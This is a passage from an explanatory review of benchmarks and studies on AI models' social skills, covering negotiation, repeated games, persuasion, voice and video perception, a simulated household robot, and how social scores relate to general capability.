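The evidence for a general weakness in communication is suggestive, and confirming it would take many more items. Only 12 items cover communication, so a gap of 9 points is about one item. The statistical analysis also treats each model's three attempts as three different models, although a model usually got an item right all three times or wrong all three times. The direction of the gap also varies by model. On the few items about conversations with several turns, Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right and Qwen 3.6 Plus got everything wrong.

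### Bargaining on a user's behalf

GPT-4 tends to open at its target price, which would cost a user money if it were buying on their behalf. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents (systems that act for a user) in two kinds of negotiation.

In the marketplace task, the agent negotiates to buy one product and knows the highest price its user would pay. The seller's minimum is below that price, so a deal is always possible, but neither side knows the other's limit. The seller always opens by asking for more than the buyer's maximum, and the two then have up to ten rounds to agree.

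In the calendar task, another person's agent asks for a meeting at a time when the user is busy. The model receives a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each slot. The other person's preferences are the exact reverse, and both people are free for at least three slots.

Microsoft Research scores the result by the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user, which it calls outcome optimality. For a purchase:

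outcome optimality = (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60. At a price of $70, the buyer gets (100 − 70) / (100 − 60) = 0.75 of the $40 between those limits, compared with 0.05 at a price of $98. A test that only checks whether the deal closed would miss this difference.

An agent can also get a good price by luck, if it accepts a generous first offer. A second measure, due diligence, therefore compares each of the agent's decisions with that of a simple program that gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours its user and concedes only when better options have run out.

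GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always completed the task, but in the marketplace they gave away almost all the available value, with outcome optimality at or near zero. They did better on the calendar tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash combined a good result with a good process 90% of the time and every model did so more than half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 failed in different ways as buyers. GPT-4.1 scored low on both measures in 95% of marketplace tasks, meaning it hardly negotiated. In roughly 90% of the tasks, the newer GPT-5.4 followed a sensible process but still got a poor price, and overall it didn't get much more for its user than GPT-4.1 did. Explicitly telling the models to seek the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's outcome optimality by 0.21 in calendar tasks and 0.12 in marketplace tasks, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

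Buyers' near-zero results in the marketplace may reflect their position as well as their skill. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash at a medium level of reasoning, and the same model also ended up near zero as a buyer at a high level of reasoning. A model that bargains so badly as a buyer is unlikely to be an excellent seller, so the right to name the first price probably gave the seller a large advantage. Testing people as buyers would show how large, but Microsoft Research reports no such comparison, so the results can't show a level gap.

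Some counterparties also tried to manipulate the agent. In the calendar task, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with them and got much worse time slots for their users. They refused more often in the marketplace. Microsoft Research suggests that bad intentions are harder for models to detect when a request sounds social.

### Games in which both players have to adjust

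A negotiation mixes many skills, and economists use simple games to separate them. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play many two-player games with one another, for ten rounds each. In every round, both players choose one of two options at the same time, and the combination determines how many points each receives. The researchers divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely in its favour.

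GPT-4 did best overall. It earned 99% of the maximum in games where one option is best for everyone and 87% in the family of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. It earned 80% in games where the players gain by making the same choice but disagree about which one is better, and 76% in games where both do best by settling for their second choice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 points each, and two who defect get 5 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This earned GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8 but cut the pair's total from 16 to 10. GPT-4 played well in the sense of earning points for itself, but few people would call this good social behaviour.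 It became more forgiving when its instructions mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

The Battle of the Sexes is a game about a couple choosing between football and ballet:

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose football** | You get 10, partner gets 7 | Both get 0 |
| **You choose ballet** | Both get 0 | You get 7, partner gets 10 |

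People often solve this by taking turns. Over ten rounds, each player then goes to their own favourite five times and the other's favourite five times, and scores 85 points. When GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. The two matched in only half the rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35. GPT-4 scored 35 points fewer than it would have by taking turns, so selfishness can't explain its choices.

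GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it watched the same game as an outsider. However, it began to take turns only when the procedure made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4.1 improved in a similar way in the inspection game that Sohail and colleagues used.

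This procedure also helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, pairs coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes when GPT-4 predicted its partner's move before choosing its own. Participants also earned more and were more likely to believe that they were playing with a person. All of them played with GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how often two people would have coordinated under the same conditions.

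Retests only partly show whether newer models still have this problem. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had four models from 2024 play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B hardly at all. A high rate of coordination doesn't prove that a model has learned to take turns, because two players can also match every time if one always gives in.

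Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.5 for two players choosing at random between two options. But this rate combines six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, and two versions of the Battle of the Sexes. It therefore can't show whether today's models would take turns with a partner who alternates. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still uses GPT-4 as its example of a model that predicts its partner will alternate but doesn't act on the prediction.

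Affonso found much larger differences in cooperation, as the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games measure it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, 1.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas that last a single round. Successive generations of models moved in opposite directions:

| Developer | Earlier small model | Later small model | Larger recent model |
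|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | GPT-5.4, 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 56.2% |

All these models were becoming more capable in other respects, so cooperation doesn't simply rise or fall with capability. Cooperation is also more a tendency than an ability. Gemini 3 Pro evidently could cooperate, since it did so in most games through the ninth round, but it never cooperated in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate and it had nothing more to gain from cooperating.

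The figures are rough because the most advanced models faced each fixed opponent only once in each game. The smaller models also played against one another, so part of the difference between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 may come from their having faced different opponents.

### Persuasion and passing as a person

Models have done far better at changing people's minds. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

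Both comparisons are demanding, because the models beat experts at the experts' own work, whereas on the written tests of emotional intelligence they beat students. A donation is also better evidence than a questionnaire, because people may tick a box to be polite but are less likely to give money for that reason. On persuasion, then, there seems to be a level gap in the models' favour. The result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from understanding the listener. A system that can answer every objection with a relevant fact, and never gets tired or annoyed, might win many arguments without any special insight into the listener.

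Jones and Bergen (2025) reported another success in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine half the time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. The rate was 56% for Llama 3.1 405B with the same instructions, 21% for GPT-4o without them, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

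Natural casual conversation is a social skill that GPT-4 seemed to lack in SOTOPIA, where its turns were long and repetitive. The persona made a large difference, though, and without it judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. The model's default style hid its ability to converse naturally, much as GPT-5's default style hid an ability when it gave lists of advice to the woman whose husband forgot their anniversary. A five-minute chat is also undemanding, because the two sides don't have to agree on anything and nobody loses money if they misunderstand each other.

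### Why winning an argument and coordinating can come apart

A persuader's goal is fixed from the start. The listener's objections affect how the persuader argues but never require a change of goal, and success depends only on what the listener does. Patience, fluency and a large stock of facts all help, and language models have plenty of each.

To coordinate, a player has to predict what the partner will do, know that the partner is making the same kind of prediction, and sometimes give up a preferred option so that their choices fit together. A player who insists on football every week may have good reasons but still spend half the evenings alone. GPT-4 predicted its partner's choices but didn't use those predictions to change its own.

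A good negotiator conceals how much they would pay, asks for more than they expect to get and is willing to disappoint the other side. Developers train models to be open and helpful, which may explain why GPT-4 began by naming its target price. GPT-4 also constantly restated what its partner had said, a related habit that Zhou and colleagues blame on training with human feedback.

Affonso's data include some direct evidence that such skills are separate. Models that cooperated a lot in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand a smaller share when they bargained over money, and a model's behavior in one situation was little help in predicting its behavior in the other.

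Persuasion can still help with coordination. A couple who can talk will often settle the football question quickly, and a persuasive partner could propose taking turns. The games that GPT-4 played badly let players choose a letter but not talk, so they excluded what language models do best. Talking isn't always enough, however, since the agents in Microsoft Research's marketplace could say whatever they liked and still got poor prices.

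The studies also differ in their models, their partners and their dates. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, while Hackenburg and colleagues published their results three years later, so some of the contrast may reflect progress over time. Microsoft Research's agents faced another model, which may be harder to persuade than a person. A fairer test would have the same current models persuade, bargain with and take turns with the same group of people, and compare them with other people doing the same tasks.

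## Tests that use voice, images and physical settings

The negotiations in SOTOPIA took place in writing. Players could gesture only by describing the gesture in words, so the others didn't have to notice it for themselves. A transcript of a face-to-face conversation leaves out a lot. Suppose a manager asks her team whether everyone can work on Saturday, and Dan answers "Sure". The transcript records that he agreed, but not his long pause, flat voice, glance at a colleague or tight smile, nor his chair pushed back from the table and the director standing behind him. Someone who was in the room would probably ask him again in private.

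### When the words and the voice disagree

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems on phone calls in which the words alone mislead. Some callers cry while insisting that nothing is wrong. Others authorise a bank transfer in a frightened voice, or agree with obvious sarcasm to enrol in something. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni all acted on the words, ending the calls, approving the transfers and enrolling the callers.

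Ending the call is perhaps defensible, since an adult who says she is fine may want to be left alone. The transfer is a clearer failure, because someone may be threatening the caller. A careful bank clerk would at least ask another question.

A post about the study on the linguistics blog Language Log is titled *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*. This criticism is literally true of cascaded systems, which transcribe what the caller says, pass the text to a language model and read the answer aloud. Transcription removes the caller's tone before the language model receives anything. An end-to-end system processes the sound itself, so it could in principle use the tone.

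*SpeechEQ* (2026) compares end-to-end and cascaded models on 2,265 spoken dialogues. The model has to combine what a speaker says with how they say it, over several turns. For example, "Do what you like" may be permission or a reproach, depending on the tone of voice, and each calls for a different reply. End-to-end models did better than cascaded ones, which suggests that they use some information from the sound. They still relied too much on the words, which *SpeechEQ* calls a "modality shortcut". It also reports a "safety trap", caused by alignment (the training meant to make models helpful and harmless), and "contextual amnesia", which apparently means losing track of earlier turns.

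The dialogues in *SpeechEQ* cover 15 subscales from the EQ-i 2.0, a questionnaire on which people rate themselves for qualities such as optimism and assertiveness. Mayer and colleagues reject this looser sense of emotional intelligence, so a model's score on *SpeechEQ* isn't comparable with a person's score on the MSCEIT 2.

A voice test works only if the speaker's tone changes the right answer. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) therefore varies the speaker's emotional tone while keeping the sentence and its background the same. Researchers often use synthetic speech for this kind of control. *EmoS* (2026), for instance, uses software to set the emotion, speed and volume of each line and to add sighs, laughter and hesitant pauses. Synthetic sadness is probably easier to hear than the sadness of someone trying to hide it, so tests that use synthetic speech may overstate how well a model would do on a real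 call. *EmoS* also includes real-world recordings.

### Friends or strangers

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and 26 models could tell from 20 seconds of conversation if two people had met before. This has a factual answer, whereas the answers to questions about emotion are often debatable. All 96 pairs, half of them strangers, discussed the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal whether they knew each other.

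The human sample was 280 people living in the United States, recruited online. Each judged 32 pairs in one format, either a transcript, a sound recording, or a video with sound.

| | Average person | Majority vote of the people who judged each pair | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

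Guessing would score 50%, so neither people nor models could tell much from the transcripts. Girard and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between the best model and the majority vote in any format, but the two may not be equal, because 96 pairs are too few to detect a difference of 5 points. The best model scored 66.7%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 75%. Choosing the best of several models after seeing the results also tends to inflate its score. Only three of the 26 entries beat chance by a statistically significant margin, and all three were Google models.

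The best models also made different mistakes from people. In video, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the familiar pairs, while the majority vote was right about 74.5% and 70.2%. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart (d′) from a lean towards one answer (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

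H is the share of familiar pairs that the judge calls familiar, F is the share of stranger pairs that the judge calls familiar, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A positive c means a lean towards "stranger". Gemini 3.5 Flash has a d′ of 1.12 and a c of 0.77, while the majority vote has a d′ of 1.16 and a c of 0.06. The model could therefore tell the pairs apart about as well as the majority vote, but it leaned much more towards answering "stranger". With the same d′ and no lean, it would have scored about 71%, almost the same as the majority vote.

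This is a difference in the pattern of answers, and it doesn't show how either group reasons. A model might favour "stranger" because most people in the world have never met each other, but Girard and colleagues doubt this explanation because some models leaned heavily the other way.

People gained 4.5 points from seeing the pair as well as hearing them. Models gained less consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 66.7%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 66.7% to 57.3% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. Some of these changes amount to only three clips, but there is no sign that the models generally use what they see.

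OpenAI's GPT Audio answered for only 45% of the recordings, and its smaller version for 28%. OpenAI may have trained them not to guess personal facts from a voice, in which case the missing answers would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of ability. But when the models did answer, they were no better than chance.

FriendBench has only one question about each clip. *SIV-Bench* (2025) is much broader, with 5,455 questions on 2,792 real-world clips that show 14 kinds of relationship, and it found that models had a limited understanding of social interaction. People and a language model wrote its questions and answers together, so its answer key is less certain than a record of whether two people had met. Its June 2025 results also predate the models that Girard and colleagues tested on video a year later, which came only from Google and Meta. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 only transcripts,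 and OpenAI's models only transcripts or sound.

### A week with a household robot

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires models to act, unlike tests in which they judge a clip. It puts models that accept both images and text in control of a simulated household robot. The OECD marked chatbots down in its social rating for having no body, but LUDIUS gives every model the same simulated body.

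The robot spends a simulated week with an older married couple, an engaged couple or two roommates. Three more weeks focus on requests that affect several people, on safety, and on the customs of a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year. Together, the weeks contain 750 scored episodes. In each episode, the model receives a panoramic picture from the robot's position and reports of what the robot has heard. The model can then have the robot take actions such as speaking, fetching an object or knocking on a door. Another language model plays the residents, mostly by choosing from scripted reactions.

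In one episode, Walter tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine. Lily, a young child, thinks it is juice and asks for some. The robot passes only if it moves the cup away, because refusing alone would leave the cup within her reach.

The three household weeks test 15 skills. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of the best model from each of six developers:

| Skills | Average pass rate |
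|---|---|
| Theory of mind, joint action, negotiation and persuasion, relationship modelling, proactive intervention | 68.2% |
| Reading social signals, taking turns in conversation, memory and personalisation, inferring what a speaker means, handling requests from several people, emotional support, following norms, knowing one's own limits, dealing with ambiguous instructions, adjusting when a request changes | 81.6% |

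Theory of mind ranked 14th of the 15 skills, at 66.1%, while memory and personalisation ranked fourth, at 87.4%. The exact rank means little, since the three lowest skills were within 5 points of one another and each skill had only about 30 episodes. The gap between memory and theory of mind is more convincing because all six models showed it. Suppose one resident has a rotten apple thrown away while another is out, and the second resident later asks for it. The robot has to remember that the apple was thrown away and also realise that the second resident doesn't know.

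Part of the gap may come from the software that Kim and colleagues put around the models. Before each episode, it extracts lasting facts, such as preferences, schedules and house rules, from the week's earlier conversations. Theory of mind often depends on knowing who was in the room at a particular moment, which a store of lasting facts could easily omit.

LUDIUS has three scores. An episode counts as passed if the right objects end up in the right places, the robot issued the right commands, or a model judge approves what it said, depending on the episode. The reasoning score is the share of episodes in which the judge finds that the robot attempted a suitable response, whether or not it succeeded. The execution score is the share of the robot's commands that worked. Averaged over all 750 episodes, the results for some of the models were:

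| Model | Episodes passed | Reasoning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 83% | 86% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 69.3% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 60.5% | 68% | 84% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after extra training (open) | 52.9% | 66% | 84% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 26.8% | 57% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 53% | 48% |

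The latest models from the leading developers beat all open models, which anybody can download. They differed from the best open models mostly in judgement. GPT-6 Astra passed 14 percentage points more episodes than Kimi K3 and scored 10 points higher on reasoning. Weaker models also had trouble carrying out their decisions. GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen3.6 often wrote a reply without issuing the command to speak, so the residents heard nothing.

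Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 on social scenarios, a life simulation game and recordings of real and simulated robots. Its pass rate nearly doubled, but its reasoning score rose by only 9 points, while its execution score rose by 22. The model did not train on the test episodes, but some of its training episodes were produced by the same process, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format.

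The surrounding software also had a large effect on the "social" score. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the episodes in the household weeks with a minimal interface, and the same model passed 79.5% with clearer commands, a searchable memory and better instructions.

The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of sampled items. But Kim and colleagues report no score for people controlling the robot, so the results can't show a level gap. An ordinary adult would presumably move the wine, but people might fail some episodes because each one accepts only one outcome. In one episode, Theo has asked the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret, and Aria asks about it. Many kind people would lie to her, but the robot fails if it does.

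### Perceiving, interpreting and acting

The best models seem to fail more often at interpreting a situation than at acting on their interpretation. GPT-6 Astra failed 16.5% of the episodes in LUDIUS. In about 11% of episodes, it did not attempt a suitable response, so mistakes in carrying out a good decision can explain at most about a third of its failures. However, the models only issue commands in a simulator, and a real robot might choose a suitable response but fail to carry it out.

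A low reasoning score could also result from poor perception. A robot that doesn't notice a resident's bowed head gets no more credit than one that notices it but misreads it as tiredness. LUDIUS makes perception easier than it would be in a real home, because the software labels recognised faces and identifies each speaker. Models lost points even with this help and might lose more without it.

FriendBench separates the stages better for its strongest video model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model distinguished friends from strangers about as well as the crowd did, but it lost accuracy by favouring one answer. Most of the other models were close to chance, and they may have missed the cues or failed to understand them. Video did not consistently improve results, which suggests that these models have particular trouble with what they see.

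Failures are harder to locate in voice systems, because a system that can't detect crying and one that detects it but ignores it would both end the call. *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using identical, neutral scripts in different vocal styles and testing perception, reasoning and response as separate stages. If a system can identify that the caller is crying and still ends the call, better detection alone won't solve the problem.

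## Whether social scores rise with general capability

GPT-6 Astra did far better than the much older GPT-4o in *LUDIUS*, the household robot test, but this doesn't establish that social skill improves with general capability. GPT-4o also had trouble issuing commands, and a comparison of two models can't separate that problem from poor social judgement. Comparing many models on many tests is more informative because it shows which scores rise and fall together.

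### Correlation across models

Suppose four models take three tests:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Comforting a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Model C | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model D | 80 | 75 | 55 |

Across the four models, mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.97. Scores for comforting a friend have a correlation of 0 with mathematics and 0.18 with coding. Model A scores lowest in both mathematics and coding but second highest in comforting.

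Researchers use factor analysis or principal component analysis, two closely related methods, to summarise a table of models' test scores. They put the tests on a common scale and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among the models. If every test has a positive weight, they call the sum a general factor.

In the example, one factor accounts for 66% of the variation in scores, but it is almost entirely technical. It correlates at 0.98 or more with mathematics and coding and at only 0.18 with comforting, so it accounts for about 3% of the differences in comforting. Without the comforting test, the factor would have accounted for 99% of the variation. The size of a general factor is therefore no evidence about whether a skill missing from the tests depends on the same ability, and only weak evidence about a skill that the other tests outnumber.

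### Evidence for a single dimension

On tests of knowledge and technical skill, models differ mostly along one dimension, so those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores, for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A ranking of models in mathematics therefore predicts their ranking in coding nearly as well as it predicts their ranking on another mathematics test.

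*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

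A general factor in test scores may reflect something other than a general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor is apparently a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at most things, so size alone can make scores on tests of different skills rise together.

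Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. If developers ignored social skill, however, it would still improve in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

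### The missing social tests

Studies of the general factor don't settle whether social skill rises with other capabilities, because they included few or no social tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combined 39 benchmarks at the time of its analysis. The post lists the 18 with the most weight in the first two components. These cover mathematics, science, programming, games, computer use, design and video, and none is a dedicated test of social or emotional skill. The nearest are probably SimpleBench, which asks trick questions about everyday situations, and The Agent Company, which simulates office work. Any social test among the other 21 would have little weight in either component.

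The index also excludes some of the best-known social tests because it accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1. The current EQ-Bench rankings, for example, use Elo ratings. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for social skill.

The other studies have the same gap. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks in its correlation study into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The benchmarks that Krakauer names test knowledge, common sense, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Haznitrama and colleagues cite similar benchmarks, except for one in which an agent converses with a simulated user, and even that one mainly tests whether the agent completes the task.

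A factor that accounts for 75% or 90% of the variation on these tests cannot show that social skill rises with other capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's social skill could have risen just as fast as its record score on the Capabilities Index, more slowly or not at all.

Another result from Haznitrama and colleagues suggests that skills outside the usual tests can be unrelated to the factor. They gave three tests adapted from neuropsychology to as many as ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but a high correlation for the combined score doesn't guarantee a high one for each part. One part, in which the model completes a pattern of pictures, correlated with that average at only 0.09, though the sample is tiny and the true figure could be much higher.

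Epoch AI suggests taking an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether its scores follow general capability. A new social test would be a reasonable choice. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. A researcher who picked only famous social tests might therefore find a weaker link than exists.

### Signs of more than one dimension

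Even without social tests, the general factor doesn't account for all the patterns in the scores. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component accounts for about half of the variation, and a second, much smaller one is borderline significant. Models that score high on the second component are relatively good at operating computers and completing office tasks, and relatively weak at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 had the lowest score.

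Anthropic, which develops Claude, has concentrated on models that write code and carry out tasks by themselves, and this work apparently didn't make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's skills depend on what its developer chooses to work on. If that is right, social skill might depend on those choices too.

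Krakauer looked for changes over time. He divided models by release date and calculated the general factor separately for each period, using the same four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Release period | Models | Share of variation in the first factor | Average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
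| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

According to Krakauer, developers in the second period mostly made models larger, which improved all their abilities together. Reasoning models then arrived in late 2024 and outperformed other models by more on some tests than on others. This explanation is plausible, but the last row contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation may also explain part of the fall. When most models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so the correlation between tests drops even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

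The decline also disappears when Krakauer adds the models in order of release and recalculates the factor for the whole group after each addition. The first factor then stays above 90% and ends at 93%. The whole group includes weak old models and strong new ones, which differ on every test, and those differences outweigh the smaller differences among recent models.

In a five-test version of the analysis, Krakauer also subtracted the general factor. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so the tests seem to form two smaller clusters in addition to the general factor. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. These negative correlations are weaker evidence of trade-offs than they appear, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, subtracting it forces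 the remaining correlations to average roughly −0.25.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, support the same general picture with a much larger sample of more than 4,000 open models. They compared possible structures for the models' scores and adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted answers held out from the analysis better than a single factor did. Some skills can therefore vary separately even when there is a strong general factor, and social skill could be one of them.

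### EQ-Bench and the effect of weak models

Researchers can compare social skills with general capability directly by giving the same models a test of each. In the best-known result, Paech found a correlation of 0.97 between scores on the original EQ-Bench and scores on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.

For each EQ-Bench question, the model rates four emotions from 0 to 10. A program rescales the ratings to total 10, sums their distances from the answer key and subtracts that sum from 10. In the forgotten birthday example, suppose the key rates the sister's hurt 5, anger 3, forgiveness 2 and amusement 0. If a model rates them 8, 8, 4 and 0, the rescaled ratings are 4, 4, 2 and 0. The model is off by one point on hurt and one on anger, so it scores 8.

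Paech hoped for a high correlation with general benchmarks such as MMLU. The paper lists agreement with them among the desirable features of a test and proposes emotional understanding as a stand-in for broad intelligence. The result may be right, but a designer who wanted to isolate emotional skill would probably have removed questions that mostly reward careful reading.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. Paech's appendix gives both scores for 16 models, whose MMLU results range from 27% to 86.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the weakest model barely beat chance and could hardly have followed a tense conversation. The scores for all 16 models reproduce the correlation of 0.97, but it falls to about 0.79 among the eight that scored at least 63% on MMLU, and to about 0.49 when GPT-4 is also excluded.

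These smaller samples can't establish how strong the correlation is among good models. With eight models, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. But the drop from 0.97 shows how much of that correlation comes from the difference between very weak and very strong models. That difference matters little to someone choosing between two leading systems, both of which can follow a conversation easily.

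Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so it could easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

EQ-Bench scores correlated much less with scores on SECEU, another test of emotional understanding that uses similar questions, than with scores on an exam in academic subjects. Two tests of the same skill would be expected to show the opposite pattern. Paech attributes the weak correlation to flaws in SECEU, which scored some very limited models above the human average. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether EQ-Bench measures emotional skill in particular or general ability applied to emotional dialogue.

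### SESI and the advice of strangers

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) concluded nearly the opposite in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. They gave 13 models nine academic tests and their own social test, SESI, which has 100 multiple-choice questions for each of five abilities, such as empathy and influencing others.

The questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for advice about relationships. In one, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying in the flat for over a month and going through the poster's belongings. The right answer is to check the lease, involve the landlord if necessary and ask for a lock on the bedroom door. One of the wrong answers accurately describes how frustrated the poster may feel but doesn't address what to do.

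GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% and GPT-4 scored 54.4%, although GPT-4 was far ahead on the academic tests. With 500 questions, chance could easily explain a difference this small. GPT-4's lack of a clear lead is more interesting, but the test's design may have contributed to it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise the posts and write the correct answers from the five most popular comments, so GPT-3.5 may have been better at recognising its own wording.

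The scores that Xu and colleagues published imply correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 between SESI and the nine academic tests, with an average of about 0.6. They call the correlation between social and academic scores relatively low, but it is low only compared with the correlations among the academic tests. The average is well above the 0.29 that Bryan and Mayer found in people between tests about people and tests about things.

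Random error in the scores could also hide a stronger link. Under the usual statistical assumptions:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If an academic test had a reliability of 0.95 and a social test only 0.60, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as about 0.60. A moderate correlation therefore does not by itself show that social and academic ability are separate.

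SESI scores also partly reflect how friendly a model tends to be. Xu and colleagues found that models often chose the friendliest answer regardless of the situation, for example by recommending tolerance however badly somebody had behaved. Models scored higher when instructed to be disagreeable than when instructed to be agreeable, and their scores fell when they were instructed to show high social intelligence. A more capable model trained to be gentler could lose points without understanding people any less well. The answer key also reflects the preferences of Reddit users, who may recommend firm boundaries more readily than a family counsellor would.

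The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. EQ-Bench's questions are about what a character feels, while SESI's are often about what somebody should do. Both studies found that models with higher academic scores tended to have higher social scores, but only EQ-Bench found the two scores almost interchangeable. Both tested early models, so neither can show whether that is true of today's best ones.

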